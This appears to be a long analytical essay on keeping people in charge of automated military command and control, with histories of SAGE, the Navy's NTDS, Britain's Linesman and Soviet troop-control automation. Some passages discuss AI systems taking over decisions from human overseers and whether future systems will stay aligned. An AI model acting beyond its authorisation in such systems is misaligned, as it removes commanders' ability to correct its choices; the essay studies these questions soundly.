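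Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, also uses military theory to argue for keeping people in charge. The OODA loop is John Boyd's model of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orientation is the understanding that gives an observation its meaning, and Boyd thought it came from heritage, culture, experience and unfolding circumstances. Johnson argues that machine learning cannot supply this understanding, because it finds patterns in past data while war is unpredictable and full of new situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay would also keep people in charge, but they equate orientation with prediction, which they expect machines to take over.

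### Which premises still hold

Most of the human advantages on Fitts's list have shrunk or disappeared. By late 2026 AI systems recognise objects and speech, recall more text than anyone could read, write much of the code at the companies that build them, and find original proofs in mathematics. Johnson's premise fits an image classifier better than it fits a model that can read a situation report, compare it with past campaigns and suggest what the enemy is doing. Such a model has a kind of orientation, drawn from text and training instead of military service, which could be better or worse than an officer's.

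Prediction and judgement have also become harder to separate, since a language model can weigh one aim against another if an officer describes both. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgement deeper into the system. But the ability to weigh aims does not give a machine the authority to choose them for a country. This premise is legal and political, so improvements in AI cannot refute it.

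Scarce data is still a problem. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, warns that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in war, because wars are rare and do not follow the rules that commerce depends on. Newer models need fewer examples to learn a new task, and simulations can provide some of them, but an enemy who works out what a model has learned will behave differently. Bainbridge's premises hold up best, because human attention and memory have not improved since 1983.

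### People as the bottleneck

The UK government's *How do human machine teamed decision makers make decisions* (2024) calls the growing use of human-machine teams in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable". Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, think such teams will fail in high-intensity war. They grant that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, but doubt that the two together will therefore outperform either alone, because a person in a system that runs at machine speed can slow down the rest of it.

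Designers expect sensors, drones and networks to produce more decisions than officers can make. Requests pile up, and each late decision makes the next ones more out of date. Officers then improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting whatever the machine proposes, or changing its settings without permission so that it handles more cases itself or shows them less detail. A person is still officially in the loop, but the machine is making the decisions. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, adopt a definition of meaningful human control that excludes this arrangement, since pressing a button without understanding why does not count.

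The bottleneck argument combines two problems, too many decisions and too little time for each. Suppose that an officer needs two minutes to review a target and so can handle 30 an hour. If 60 an hour arrive, the backlog after four hours is 120, and a new request waits four hours. A second officer would have prevented this. Hill and Gerras reply that help is hard to find when everyone is overloaded. This is a good point about staffing, but it does not show that human control is impossible. If each target allows only ten seconds, however, extra officers do not help, because each review still takes two minutes. The argument is therefore much stronger when targets are fast than when they are numerous.

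Their main example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added value as a human". At that pace, even 60 targets would take only 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the day, this user had time to look longer, so trust in the software or pressure to produce targets explains the haste better than machine speed does. People can also distrust a machine's output prematurely, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied as "algorithm aversion" among cadets at West Point.

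Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes further than Hill and Gerras. He predicts that AI will control military operations entirely, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. If one side can complete many control cycles while the other waits for an officer's decision, the slower side will be responding to a situation that has already changed. Lacey expects victory to depend on commander's intent, the statement of what a commander wants to achieve, and on the military education behind it. Whoever writes that statement needs a very deep understanding of war if nobody can correct a badly chosen aim once the fighting starts.

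Lacey's prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035. He also assumes that such systems will remain aligned, meaning that they will keep pursuing what their users want. Developers can't yet guarantee this. As evidence of what AI already does, he reports that the Maven targeting system made targeting five times faster, that adding the language model Claude brought a further tenfold increase, and that this made possible more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. But he presents Maven as a forerunner of full AI control, so the figures are evidence for faster decision support and don't show how much an army would gain by removing people altogether.

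Stating intent in advance would also centralise command, as Hinote's pre-trained algorithms would if only headquarters could change them. If the machine cannot depart from its orders the way a subordinate can under mission command, the senior officer who wrote the intent has already decided for every unit, including in the improbable cases that Licklider wanted people to handle.

### Matching tasks to machines

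McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), mainly from the Army Research Laboratory, argue in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* that the roles of people and AI in a headquarters should depend on how complex a task is, how much time it allows and how certain the information is. They reject both limiting AI to assisting people and using it to replace most of them. Machines could do some simple sub-tasks alone, and would take over more of them as the technology improved. For planning, the researchers imagine software that continually generates courses of action. Officers would correct these by speaking, sketching or moving units on a virtual map, and would still make the final choice.

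They also warn that automation can remove work that only looks wasteful. Staffs repeat and rephrase orders partly to make sure everyone understands the plan. Madison and colleagues cite the back brief, in which subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out an order. If software writes the explanation, the commander learns much less about whether the subordinate has understood. McDowell and colleagues hope that shared software could provide some of this understanding in another way. In one of their fictional scenarios, jamming cuts off several units, but a major can still act because the software predicts which plans the other units will be considering. This would let scattered units coordinate without a headquarters, though the scenario does not test whether it would work.

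Researchers at RAND took a more formal approach for the U.S. Air Force. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) describe a task by ten characteristics, including the speed of operations, the rate of change in the environment, the difficulty of the problem, the amount of data, the clarity of the goals and the stakes. A panel of experts rated which capabilities of an AI system matter for each characteristic. The researchers then examined three tasks. For planning air attacks, they compared an optimisation program, which searches for the best overall plan, with a simpler rule that builds a plan step by step. For managing sensors, they used a program that learns by trial and error, and for rescuing isolated personnel, they examined a human-machine team. The ratings predate today's language models, so the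 list of characteristics is likely to stay useful for longer than the choice of methods.

### Allocating interceptors in three ways

Suppose that four missiles are approaching four places and a battalion has four interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. The commander has given each place a value. Firing *n* interceptors at a missile saves, on average, the value of the place it threatens multiplied by (1 − 0.3ⁿ). One of the places is a group of warehouses, which were empty when the commander valued them at 2. Refugees have since moved in, and the commander would now value them at 10.

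| Place under threat | Value | Interceptors: rule of thumb | Interceptors: computer with old values | Interceptors: computer after an officer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Port | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel depot | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouses | 2, now 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average value saved** | | **14.6** | **16.1** | **21.0** |

In the manual design, an officer studies the tracks and fires two interceptors at each of the most important threats. This wastes some interceptors, but an officer who knows about the refugees would defend the airfield and the warehouses, saving 18.2 points, more than the computer saves with old values. The officer also stays in practice. But if each missile takes 15 seconds to assess and the battalion has a minute before its last useful launch, the officer could not assess eight missiles in time.

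In the teamed design, the computer proposes an allocation within a second, and the officer spends 20 seconds checking it and corrects the value of the warehouses. If an interceptor needs another 30 seconds to reach its target, the crew can see whether it hit before deciding to fire again. If the crew had more interceptors, firing a second one only after a miss would use an average of 1.3 per target instead of 2, with the same 91 per cent chance of success. However, the officer has to notice the one wrong value after perhaps a hundred correct lists. If the raid allows only ten seconds, the officer can do little more than approve the list.

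The fully automated design can still act within ten seconds, and can handle 40 missiles almost as easily as four. But it saves only 16.1 points if its values have not been updated to account for the refugees, and every battery using the same values will make the same mistake. An AI system that reads incoming reports might raise the value on its own, but someone must first have authorised it to weigh refugees against a fuel depot.

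Officers could also make most of their judgements before the raid, revising the values whenever news arrives and letting the computer allocate interceptors once missiles appear. This would save the full 21 points within a second if the news came in time. Like Hinote's algorithms, it would require a rule about who may change the values. It would not help with facts that emerge only after the missiles are in the air, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder crossing their path. An officer's veto could save that aircraft if there were enough time to recognise it.

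## Air defence and naval systems in the United States and Britain

A case history follows one system through its records, from first proposal to shutdown. It can show the order of events, who wanted what, and how a design changed who made a decision, but not what would have happened under a different design, because nobody built the alternative and ran it against the same enemy. The records of the big Cold War air-defence networks are also limited because none of the networks ever faced the bomber raid it was built for. Comparing systems that dealt with similar problems helps, although defending a fleet differs from defending a continent in more than the computers used.

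### From radar to interceptor in SAGE

Before SAGE, American controllers directed fighters from the radar stations. Operators read positions off their screens and passed them on by voice, plotters marked them on a board, and a controller talked the pilot towards the target. Volmar's *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), a history drawn largely from Air Force archives, identifies this "telling" by voice as the greatest source of errors and delays. In a passage reprinted in O'Reilly's *AN/FSQ-7*, Robert Everett, one of SAGE's engineers, said the Air Force instead needed a complete, current picture of wide areas of the country and rapid control of weapons.

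In SAGE, equipment at each radar station converted the radar returns into digital data and sent them over telephone lines to a direction centre. The centre was a concrete blockhouse with two AN/FSQ-7 computers, one working and one on standby. A standard search radar rotated four times a minute, so the computer had 15 seconds to take in each sweep, match the returns to the tracks it already held, and update the displays.

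The crew worked in sections. Surveillance operators watched the tracks. Identification operators classified them as friendly, hostile or unknown, while the computer compared each one with flight plans and with the coded replies of friendly aircraft. Weapons officers chose a fighter or missile for each hostile track, starting from the computer's recommendation. The computer calculated an interception course and sent it by radio link to the pilot or directly to the autopilot. It also steered BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, until the missile was close enough to find the target with its own radar.

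The system was "semi-automatic" because people had a role in each of these stages. The proposal that led to SAGE, written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the winter of 1952–53, assigned routine comparisons and calculations to machines. People would recognise complex patterns and handle events too rare to be worth programming. Licklider later complained about people being left with roughly this kind of work. A commander would also approve any machine decision that affected the safety of people or aircraft. The degree of automation varied by task. On the ten-point scale that Parasuraman and colleagues later used, choosing a weapon was at about level 5, because the officer had to accept the recommendation. Steering the fighter was at level 6 or higher, because the controller stepped in only if something looked wrong.

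The program did its tasks in a fixed order, and each had to finish before the next could start. Lincoln's proposal estimated that processing would leave 4.7 seconds of each 15-second cycle to spare, but with too many aircraft the cycle could overrun. Displays then refreshed late or went dark, tracks fell behind the aircraft, and the computer could lose operators' entries. People passing tracks by voice had been slower, but when overloaded they could leave out whatever seemed unimportant.

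### Why the centres were few and large

SAGE centralised the direction of fighters only to the regional level, moving it from the radar stations to the direction centres rather than to national headquarters in Colorado. The Air Force's Air Defense Command had wanted this change before it had the computer. Aircraft were getting faster, and the Command wanted to move surveillance and control from individual radar sites to its regional divisions and abolish as many of the headquarters in between as it could.

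The number of intermediate headquarters the command could abolish depended partly on how many tracks one centre could follow. For planning, the command assumed that a direction centre could follow 100 tracks and the control centre above it 500. If the new equipment could follow fewer, busy areas would need more intermediate headquarters.

The computers in the SAGE air defence system were too large and expensive to install beside every radar, which favoured centralisation. According to the Computer History Museum (2017), those at each command centre used more than 49,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 250 tons and consumed three megawatts of power. In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centres for $1.161 billion, but it built only 22. The museum puts the cost of the whole system at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, while Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion.

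### The rival design

In September 1952 the University of Michigan, working with an Air Force laboratory at Rome, New York, proposed a less centralised option for the Air Force, the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS). It adapted a British naval display system in which an operator marked an aircraft with a trackball or joystick, and electronic circuits then tracked it unless it turned too sharply. One operator could watch about ten aircraft this way.

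ADIS would have kept direction centres at the main radars, each guiding its own fighters, and linked them to a control centre. A direction centre needed 1.67 seconds to send all its tracks, so eight sending in turn would need 13.4 seconds. Every site in a division could therefore have the same tracks before the radars finished their next sweep.

| | Michigan's ADIS | Lincoln Laboratory's design, later SAGE |
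|---|---|---|
| Where controllers direct the fighters | Direction centres at the main radars | One centre for the whole sector |
| Tracks held | 100 local and 60 relayed at each direction centre, 500 at the control centre | 600 at the sector's centre |
| Entering a new aircraft | An operator marks it | A general-purpose computer picks it out |
| Date its designers promised | 1955 | 1955 |
| Date its rivals predicted | 1958 | 1958 to 1960 |

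The senior headquarters would have seen a similar number of aircraft in either design, but in only one would it also have directed the fighters. The first SAGE sector opened in 1958, so Michigan's side was right about Lincoln's schedule. Lincoln's prediction about Michigan's schedule was never tested.

The Air Defense Command, which would have to use whichever system was chosen, asked for ADIS in October 1952. In January 1953 James Killian, the president of MIT, threatened for the second time in 13 months to withdraw the university from its air-defence work, and proposed an outside review of ADIS and MIT's own design. The Secretary of the Air Force replied by courier within days. In May the Air Force stopped funding ADIS. Bell Telephone Laboratories finished its review in December, too late to matter, and its findings were not entirely favourable to MIT. Air Force regulations required a statement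 of operational need before any of these steps, but headquarters did not approve one until February 1955.

Volmar explains these events with the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which problems and solutions arise separately inside an organisation and people match those that are present at the same time. Engineers at MIT had a computer called Whirlwind, which had begun as part of a Navy flight trainer, and its sponsor was losing patience with the cost. The Air Force was worried about Soviet bombers. Officials matched the computer to the Air Force's problem and later described the result as a reasoned response to the threat. Norman Kristy, a RAND analyst who visited SAGE sites in 1963, reported a common view that SAGE had been "designed backward".

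The dates are strong evidence that the eventual user's stated needs did not drive the choice, but much weaker evidence that the choice was wrong. Western Electric, the company best suited to build ADIS, returned the specifications without comment, and few other companies made serious bids. Volmar finds Lincoln's technical criticism of ADIS reasonable and cannot establish who made the final decision. The Air Defense Command already wanted to centralise, but institutional politics helped to decide how far centralisation went and which machine was used.

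Lincoln's proposal left the question of authority to the software. Under it, the system could have "any desired degree of centralization or decentralization", since a new program would be enough to change the organisation. Lincoln expected that 5 to 20 people could keep the entire network's programs up to date. In practice, each site needed about that many to adapt its own copy, and the contractor in California employed several hundred programmers. A sector commander who wanted to work differently depended on people outside the chain of command. Hinote's pre-trained algorithms would raise the same problem, and experience with SAGE suggests that the right to change the software can be of little use without the staff to do it.

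Some of SAGE's former leaders later warned that as computers spread through nuclear operations, future leaders would have only the options that engineers had foreseen. Volmar notes that the former leaders offered their own expertise as the remedy.

### Who should direct the Nike batteries

The U.S. Army had its own anti-aircraft missile, Nike, and by 1955 it was developing a computerised control system, Missile Master, to assign targets to the batteries around a defended area. The Air Force planned to have SAGE send the batteries their firing instructions instead. Rivalry between the services was pervasive. Earnest (1989), in *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, recalled that SAGE's purposes included countering the "political threat" of Nike as well as the threat of Soviet bombers.

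General Earle Partridge led both the Air Defense Command and the Continental Air Defense Command, a joint headquarters whose charter gave him, on paper, operational control over the air-defence forces of all the services. Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who led the Army's anti-aircraft units, thought the Air Force's plan usurped his authority. He argued that it affected the Army's doctrine, organisation and logistics so deeply that the Army should decide how its units were directed in combat. Partridge replied that authority to control a weapon included the right to specify how it was controlled.

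The two sides took their dispute to Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, in May 1956. Partridge brought Major General Kenneth Bergquist, who had built an air-defence information centre in Hawaii in the months before Pearl Harbor. Bergquist had seen divided authority. In 1941, an American controller coordinated units he did not command, whereas the Royal Air Force's senior duty officer had commanded the whole air-defence organisation in the Battle of Britain. Bergquist told Wilson that control belonged at the level with enough information to use all the weapons together, and that a second radar network would waste money and could interfere with the first.

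Watling made the same case for holding scarce missiles centrally 60 years later, about rockets rather than fighters and Nikes. The Army could answer that it had designed Missile Master around its own weapon and knew best what the crews needed. Volmar points out that the Air Defense Command had used much the same argument in favour of ADIS. The two systems were also incompatible. Missile Master's data links ran at 750 bits a second and SAGE's at 1,300, so somebody would have to design and pay for a converter, and the two services had no common budget.

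The settlement kept Missile Master and connected it to SAGE. The SAGE direction centre sent aircraft tracks and identities to the Army's command post and could give it orders, such as to hold fire, but Army officers at the post normally chose which battery would engage which aircraft. By the early 1960s, the Army used Missile Master for its large defended areas and a smaller system called BIRDIE for the others, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Peak Deployment*.

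The Air Force won control of the overall battle, and the Army kept control of the individual batteries. The duplication that Bergquist had criticised was real and expensive, but it also meant that Nike crews would still have their own radars and command post if SAGE stopped working.

### The backup for SAGE

By the time SAGE was ready, it was quite likely to lose direction centres in a war. The centres stood above ground on major air bases. Their designers had planned for bombers, but the Soviet Union was investing in missiles, which could destroy a centre before the first bomber came within range. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, expected the centres to be among the first targets of a nuclear war, and added that SAGE was easy to jam.

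The Air Force first planned to build "super combat centres" hundreds of feet underground, with computers that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. It cancelled some of the ordinary centres to pay for them, then suspended the new programme late in 1959, when digging had begun only at North Bay, Ontario. North Bay opened in 1963 with the old vacuum-tube computers. By then five other centres had closed, each after four years of operation or less.

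The next plan, from 1962, was Back-Up Interceptor Control, or BUIC. Selected radar stations were given command posts where a crew could take over the local centre's work if missiles destroyed the centre before the bombers arrived. At first these crews worked by hand. Later in the decade they got transistorised computers, and by 1972 the Air Force considered 12 of the most advanced BUIC stations and the six remaining SAGE centres enough for its much smaller fighter force. Those six centres ran until 1983.

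BUIC put the direction of fighters back at radar stations, where it had been before SAGE. Smaller, cheaper computers made this possible and removed one of the original reasons for having so few centres. Centralisation adopted because equipment is expensive may therefore last for only one generation of that equipment, although the buildings and working habits last longer.

Crews given this kind of delegated authority can also find it hard to know when to use it. A BUIC crew was to take over when the centre was destroyed, but from a radar station it might not be able to tell a destroyed centre from a broken telephone line. If it took over too early, it might send fighters after aircraft that the centre was already handling, and if it waited for certainty, it might let the bombers through.

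### One picture among many ships

The U.S. Navy authorised the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in April 1956, a month before the Nike hearing. According to Boslaugh's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, the project started with one commander as coordinator and another as his assistant. They faced a problem like SAGE's. Attacking aircraft were getting faster, several ships could reach the same target with their missiles, and sailors were still plotting contacts by hand. The Navy had tested a version of the British display system that Michigan borrowed for ADIS, but rejected it as too bulky and delicate for use at sea.

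Each ship with NTDS carried digital computers. The ship's operators entered and identified contacts, and radio links shared the resulting tracks with other ships. On the main link, Link 11, one station called the ships in turn, and each answered by broadcasting its tracks to all the rest. *NTDS Data Transmission Subsystems*, a training text, explains that the computers exchanged this information without a person relaying it. The exception was a ship receiving Link 14, a slower broadcast for vessels without the computers.

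Some of the officers who would use the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) came to the project office to announce that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do", according to ETHW's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, a first-hand history. They were particularly firm that it would not fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and some promised to leave it switched off. The engineers answered that they had designed it to aid the officers' judgement. By December 1966, 15 American ships were operating the system. ETHW's *Legacy of NTDS* reports that ships from six navies could exchange target information over Link 11.

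If a missile destroyed a SAGE centre, everyone in that sector would lose the air picture. If a ship sank, the fleet would lose that ship's radar and weapons, but the other ships would keep the tracks they had and could go on fighting. The Navy had little choice about spreading its computers across the fleet, because ships can't run telephone lines to a central computer and any of them may have to fight alone. This arrangement also had drawbacks. Each ship had to know its own position accurately, or one aircraft reported by two ships would appear on the screens as two. A fleet that was hiding had to stop transmitting, which left each ship with only what its own sensors could find.

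Distributing computers across the fleet left open who could make decisions. The data links carried commands as well as tracks, so an admiral who saw every contact in the fleet could direct each ship's missiles through the same equipment or leave those decisions to the captains.

### Command by negation

The U.S. Navy has usually relied on command by negation, in which a subordinate acts on their own judgement and reports the action, and the superior intervenes only if there is a reason to stop it. In the 1970s the Navy built this older practice into its composite warfare commander concept. The admiral appoints separate officers to defend the force against aircraft, surface ships and submarines, and each may give orders to ships and aircraft without asking first. For example, the air-defence commander can send two fighters to investigate a contact, and the admiral can recall them if another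 job matters more.

Command by negation has the same structure as having a person on the loop, except that an officer, instead of a machine, acts unless stopped. Suppose subordinates want to take 60 actions in an hour and the admiral would object to three. If every action needs approval, the admiral must answer 60 requests, which takes the whole hour at one minute each. Under command by negation, the admiral sends three messages.

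The two methods also have different effects when the radios fail. Approval stops all 60 actions, including the 57 good ones, while negation lets all 60 go ahead, including the three bad ones. Negation does less harm as long as a bad action does less than 19 times the harm of missing a good one (57 divided by 3). Sending a fighter to look at the wrong aircraft is well below that threshold, but firing a nuclear-tipped missile at that aircraft is above it, so the officers who worried about their missiles were right to do so.

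A veto is only useful if the superior learns of the action in time, and NTDS helped with this. An admiral with the shared picture could see that two ships were about to engage the same aircraft without waiting for either to report it. But the Navy was already in the habit of delegating before NTDS, and the formal concept came after it, so the order of events doesn't support the idea that computers gave the Navy its doctrine.

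### Linesman and its replacement

Britain went further towards a single centre than the United States did. Linesman, which the Royal Air Force planned from about 1960, would bring the data from the main radar stations to one building at West Drayton, near Heathrow. One staff there would put together the air picture for the whole country and direct the fighters. Britain was small enough for a single centre to do this. Putting the centre next to civil air-traffic control was also meant to save money and keep fighters away from airliners.

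The West Drayton building stood above ground with no real protection against bombs. British planners in the late 1950s expected any major war to begin with hydrogen bombs and end quickly. They wanted air defence mainly to give warning and to stop Soviet aircraft from jamming the radars ahead of an attack, so they saw little reason to pay for a bunker. But by the time Linesman became fully operational in 1974, NATO had changed its strategy. Since 1967 it had expected that a war might start with conventional weapons and go on for some time. In such a war, a few ordinary bombs on West Drayton, or on the communications links leading into it, could have deprived the RAF of its national air picture.

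The RAF gave radar stations standby equipment for controlling fighters locally, much as the Americans had done with BUIC. It then replaced Linesman with the Improved United Kingdom Air Defence Ground Environment, which entered full service in the early 1990s after long delays. The new system divided the work among several control centres, including underground ones at Buchan and Boulmer in the north and Neatishead in Norfolk. A digital network connected them so that one could take over if another was lost, but overall command of the air battle stayed in a single headquarters bunker at High Wycombe.

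## Soviet and Russian automation of troop control

The Soviet armed forces already had a very centralised command when computers arrived, and some senior officers wanted to centralise it further. Marshal Matvei Zakharov, who led the General Staff for most of the 1960s, wrote in 1963 that the role of centralised leadership was growing sharply and that the wartime level of centralisation no longer met modern requirements. In the article, available in English as the CIA's *Raising Troop Control to the Level of Modern Requirements* (1975), he argued that nuclear missiles left commanders no time for prolonged reflection or conferences with subordinates, and that staffs would need machines to cope with the flow of information.

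Zakharov was writing for a secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*, which circulated down to division commanders and which the CIA later translated. Officers criticised their own equipment fairly openly in it, so their articles are good evidence of what they wanted from automation and what was going wrong with it, but much weaker evidence of how it would have worked in a war.

### What computers were supposed to do

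"Troop control" is the Soviet term for command and control. The 1968 lecture by Anureyev and Khabarov that contains the control-time inequality also explains which parts of troop control they thought machines could take over. In the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976), they insist that computers do not replace the commander at any stage. They distinguish "automatic" systems, which people only monitor, from "automated" ones, in which a commander decides with a computer's help. They allow automatic systems only for weapons and equipment, such as for guiding a missile to its target.

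Their reason was partly practical. Engineers can fairly easily write rules for steering a missile, but a staff's work depends on relations between different kinds of troops, echelons and departments, which are much harder to put into a formula. The lecturers also held that a commander's decision always involves more than the calculations behind it.

They wanted to introduce the equipment in stages. Staffs would first get secure telephones, cipher machines, copiers and calculators. Officers would then gain experience with ordinary computers while programmers improved the software. The army would build an integrated system only after that. The main part of this system would connect every headquarters from the battalion up to the front, a wartime grouping of several armies. Specialised systems for missiles and artillery, air defence, aviation and supply would connect to this main part. Each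 front would also have links to its neighbours and to the General Staff, whose system would reach the general staffs of the other Warsaw Pact countries.

The highest staffs got computers first. By 1970 the General Staff was nearing the end of a stage in which it used separate computers for separate problems, according to Zakharov's later article in the CIA's *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment* (1975). Research institutes were working on about 300 such problems for it, and some were out of date before the programmers had finished. The computers did the arithmetic, but officers still had to collect and prepare the data by conventional means.

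### Leningrad's computer centre

The main trial took place in the Leningrad Military District, one of the regional commands that ran the army in peacetime. In 1963 the military decided to use a civilian computer, the URAL-4, in a system there called OPYT. According to *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information* (Abramov and Savelyev, 1978), a regiment with its own garrison would telegraph its figures to its division on a standard form. The division would combine them with those of its other units and send the result to the district's computer centre. If the division belonged to an army, the army's headquarters would receive the data at the same time.

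Much of this was routine administration, such as tracking fuel, food and ammunition. During exercises the computer also calculated nuclear strikes, marches and radiation doses. At first the planners deliberately kept the staff's departments and habits unchanged. Zakharov later called for changing them, because he did not want officers to fit new equipment to old methods.

OPYT saved even more labour than time. Everyday problems took 6.4 times less work than by hand, and the lecturers reported that staffs had been spending 70 to 80 per cent of their time on accounts, plans and records. But in exercises, commanders typically waited 60 to 90 minutes for an answer, and the computer was calculating for only about 5 per cent of that time. A faster computer could have saved only a few minutes, while experienced officers and good preparation cut the wait to 25 or 30 minutes.

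Transmission errors were another problem. The computer could tolerate about one wrong character in 100,000, but ordinary wire links produced one in 1,000 and radio links one in 100. A front's staff handled about a million characters a day, which would mean about 1,000 errors by wire or 10,000 by radio, when the computer could tolerate only about ten. Operators could reach the required standard by reading messages back or sending them three times, but both took time.

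### A cheap system or a complete one

Lieutenant General P. Kurochkin, who had supervised the development of OPYT, wanted to use the idea in wartime. In early 1968 he proposed, in *Speeding up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (translated in 1976), putting a mobile civilian computer, the MINSK-22, at the headquarters of each front and army, with a second in reserve. Existing communications would carry the data. He estimated that this would cost several dozen times less than an integrated system with purpose-built computers down to division level and automatic transmitters in the battalions.

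Five colonels replied to him later that year under the same title (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976). They mostly accepted civilian computers for peacetime work and training, but four of the five rejected them as a basis for controlling troops in combat. Kolgushkin objected that solving problems 3.1 times faster, as OPYT did, was no use if the enemy could still fire first. He wanted urgent data to move 20 to 30 times faster.

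According to Chernyshev, an army's staff could need two to three hours after a massed nuclear strike to collect and process a complete report of the situation, while American Pershing missiles would stay in position for about 30 minutes and nuclear artillery for about five. His modelling suggested that automating the calculations alone would shorten the whole control cycle by only 16 per cent, which would cut a two-hour process to 101 minutes. Even a 3.1-fold improvement in the whole process would leave 39 minutes, and a 20-fold improvement six. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a staff does not need a complete report to attack one launcher, but it shows why he wanted to automate the reporting as well as the calculations.

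This explains the demand to automate from the bottom up. Chernyshev estimated that if automation started at the battalion, troops could begin carrying out the army commander's decision three to four times sooner than if it started at the army's own staff. Battalions would get machines to speed up reports to higher staffs and orders from them, but he did not propose that battalions decide more for themselves.

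Kurochkin's supporters also had a good argument, because his system was available. Khabarov, apparently the officer who co-wrote the lecture, pointed out that a computer could work out how to allocate mobilised personnel in eight to ten hours, a job that took 30 officers at least two months. He wanted to use existing computers while work on the integrated system continued.

The dispute may have been less open than it looks. Kern (1981), in *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context*, warns that Soviet journals often staged debates about questions the leadership had already settled. He was writing about public journals, but the timing here fits the same pattern. Work on an integrated field system had begun in 1964, and the defence minister had ordered MINSK-22 computers for every military district in September 1967, before Kurochkin's article appeared. The officers were probably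 arguing over how much money and attention each programme should get.

### Manevr

The integrated system was called Manevr ("manoeuvre"). The most detailed account, Military Review's *Maneuver*, is undated and very favourable to the designers, so its dates and descriptions are more useful than its praise. The government ordered the system in May 1964, and a design bureau in Minsk took over the work. More than 500 organisations in the Soviet Union and its allies eventually took part.

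Manevr put computers, map displays and data radios into armoured command vehicles. A division and its regiments had 26 vehicles, and the army and front levels about 100. The system collected reports from units and reconnaissance, gave staffs a shared picture, and sent orders in a standard coded form. It covered artillery, air defence and supply as well as tanks and infantry, with a related system for aircraft. The designers aimed to shorten the control cycle at least tenfold compared with manual work. That target was closer to what Kolgushkin had asked for than to what OPYT delivered, but no published trial shows whether Manevr met it.

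In 1968, one of the colonels wrote that the more complex equipment might be "slightly delayed" in reaching the troops. State tests ended in November 1981, and the army adopted the part of the system for divisions and regiments in December 1982, more than 18 years after the original order.

Soviet computers were significantly slower than Western ones and had less memory, so the designers had to spread the work over several machines. Engineers also had to keep four to seven radios in one armoured vehicle from interfering with each other. The colonels had already complained that no single body directed automation in the ground forces, and that ten years of uncoordinated spending on separate projects had produced incompatible equipment. The improved version of Manevr was ready in 1988, but only individual prototypes reached a few districts and academies before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

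Kurochkin's cheaper system would have given field staffs something to use during those years. Malenko, the colonel who wrote about communications, expected operators to repeat messages over damaged links while the information went out of date, and Kurochkin's system might have failed in that way.

### Tighter control or more initiative?

Kern, then a U.S. Army captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought that automation appealed to Soviet leaders because they did not trust their subordinates. A computer applies the approved method every time and has no political ambitions. When communications fail, a unit can also follow responses that headquarters stored in the unit's computer beforehand, much like Hinote's pre-trained algorithms.

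Kern found that when Soviet writers called for initiative, they usually meant finding the best way to carry out an order. He retells a story from the army newspaper *Red Star* about a lieutenant who led his convoy into a bog because it lay on the prescribed route. Other drivers had gone round it, and the lieutenant's commander had told him to use his judgement. The newspaper criticised the lieutenant, but he had probably kept to the route because he had learned that deviating from the plan was dangerous.

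The main evidence that automation encouraged decentralisation comes from air defence. Soviet specialists accepted that missile units might have to fight without central direction when warning was short. Kern suggests that advanced algorithms made the leadership more willing to allow this, and that automation might spread decentralisation to the rest of the army. But he notes that Soviet air-defence units had acted independently in the Second World War, before they had such algorithms. The shortage of time is therefore the simpler explanation for their independence.

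Snyder (1987), in *Soviet Troop Control and the Power Distribution*, a thesis from the same school, concludes that new technology had allowed the Soviets to centralise more. He explains this by the need to send reserves wherever the enemy's line has broken, which resembles Watling's case for holding scarce missiles centrally. The Soviet solution, which needed no computers, was to send representatives of the high command to the decisive place with authority to make such decisions on the spot. This moved the decisions closer to the fighting without giving them to the local commander.

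Both theses rely on translated Soviet publications and Western analysis, so they describe doctrine better than behaviour, but the secret articles support their general conclusion. The articles often describe automation as freeing time for creative work, but only for the commanders and staffs whom the computer serves. None of them proposes using automation to give a regiment more freedom from its division. The lecturers could sincerely oppose replacing the commander with a machine and still want the machine to make subordinates more obedient.

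### Perimeter

Soviet nuclear planners had to prepare for an American strike that killed the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was designed for this case. It used rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, one such rocket transmitted an order that launched an intercontinental missile at another range.

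Designers also considered a fully automatic variant, known as the "Dead Hand". Sensors would detect nuclear explosions, computers would determine that the leadership had stopped communicating, and the system would launch the missiles without anyone's approval. According to Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, the Soviet leadership rejected this and kept a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The crew could launch the command rockets only if the leadership had activated the system in advance, contact with the leadership had been lost, and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

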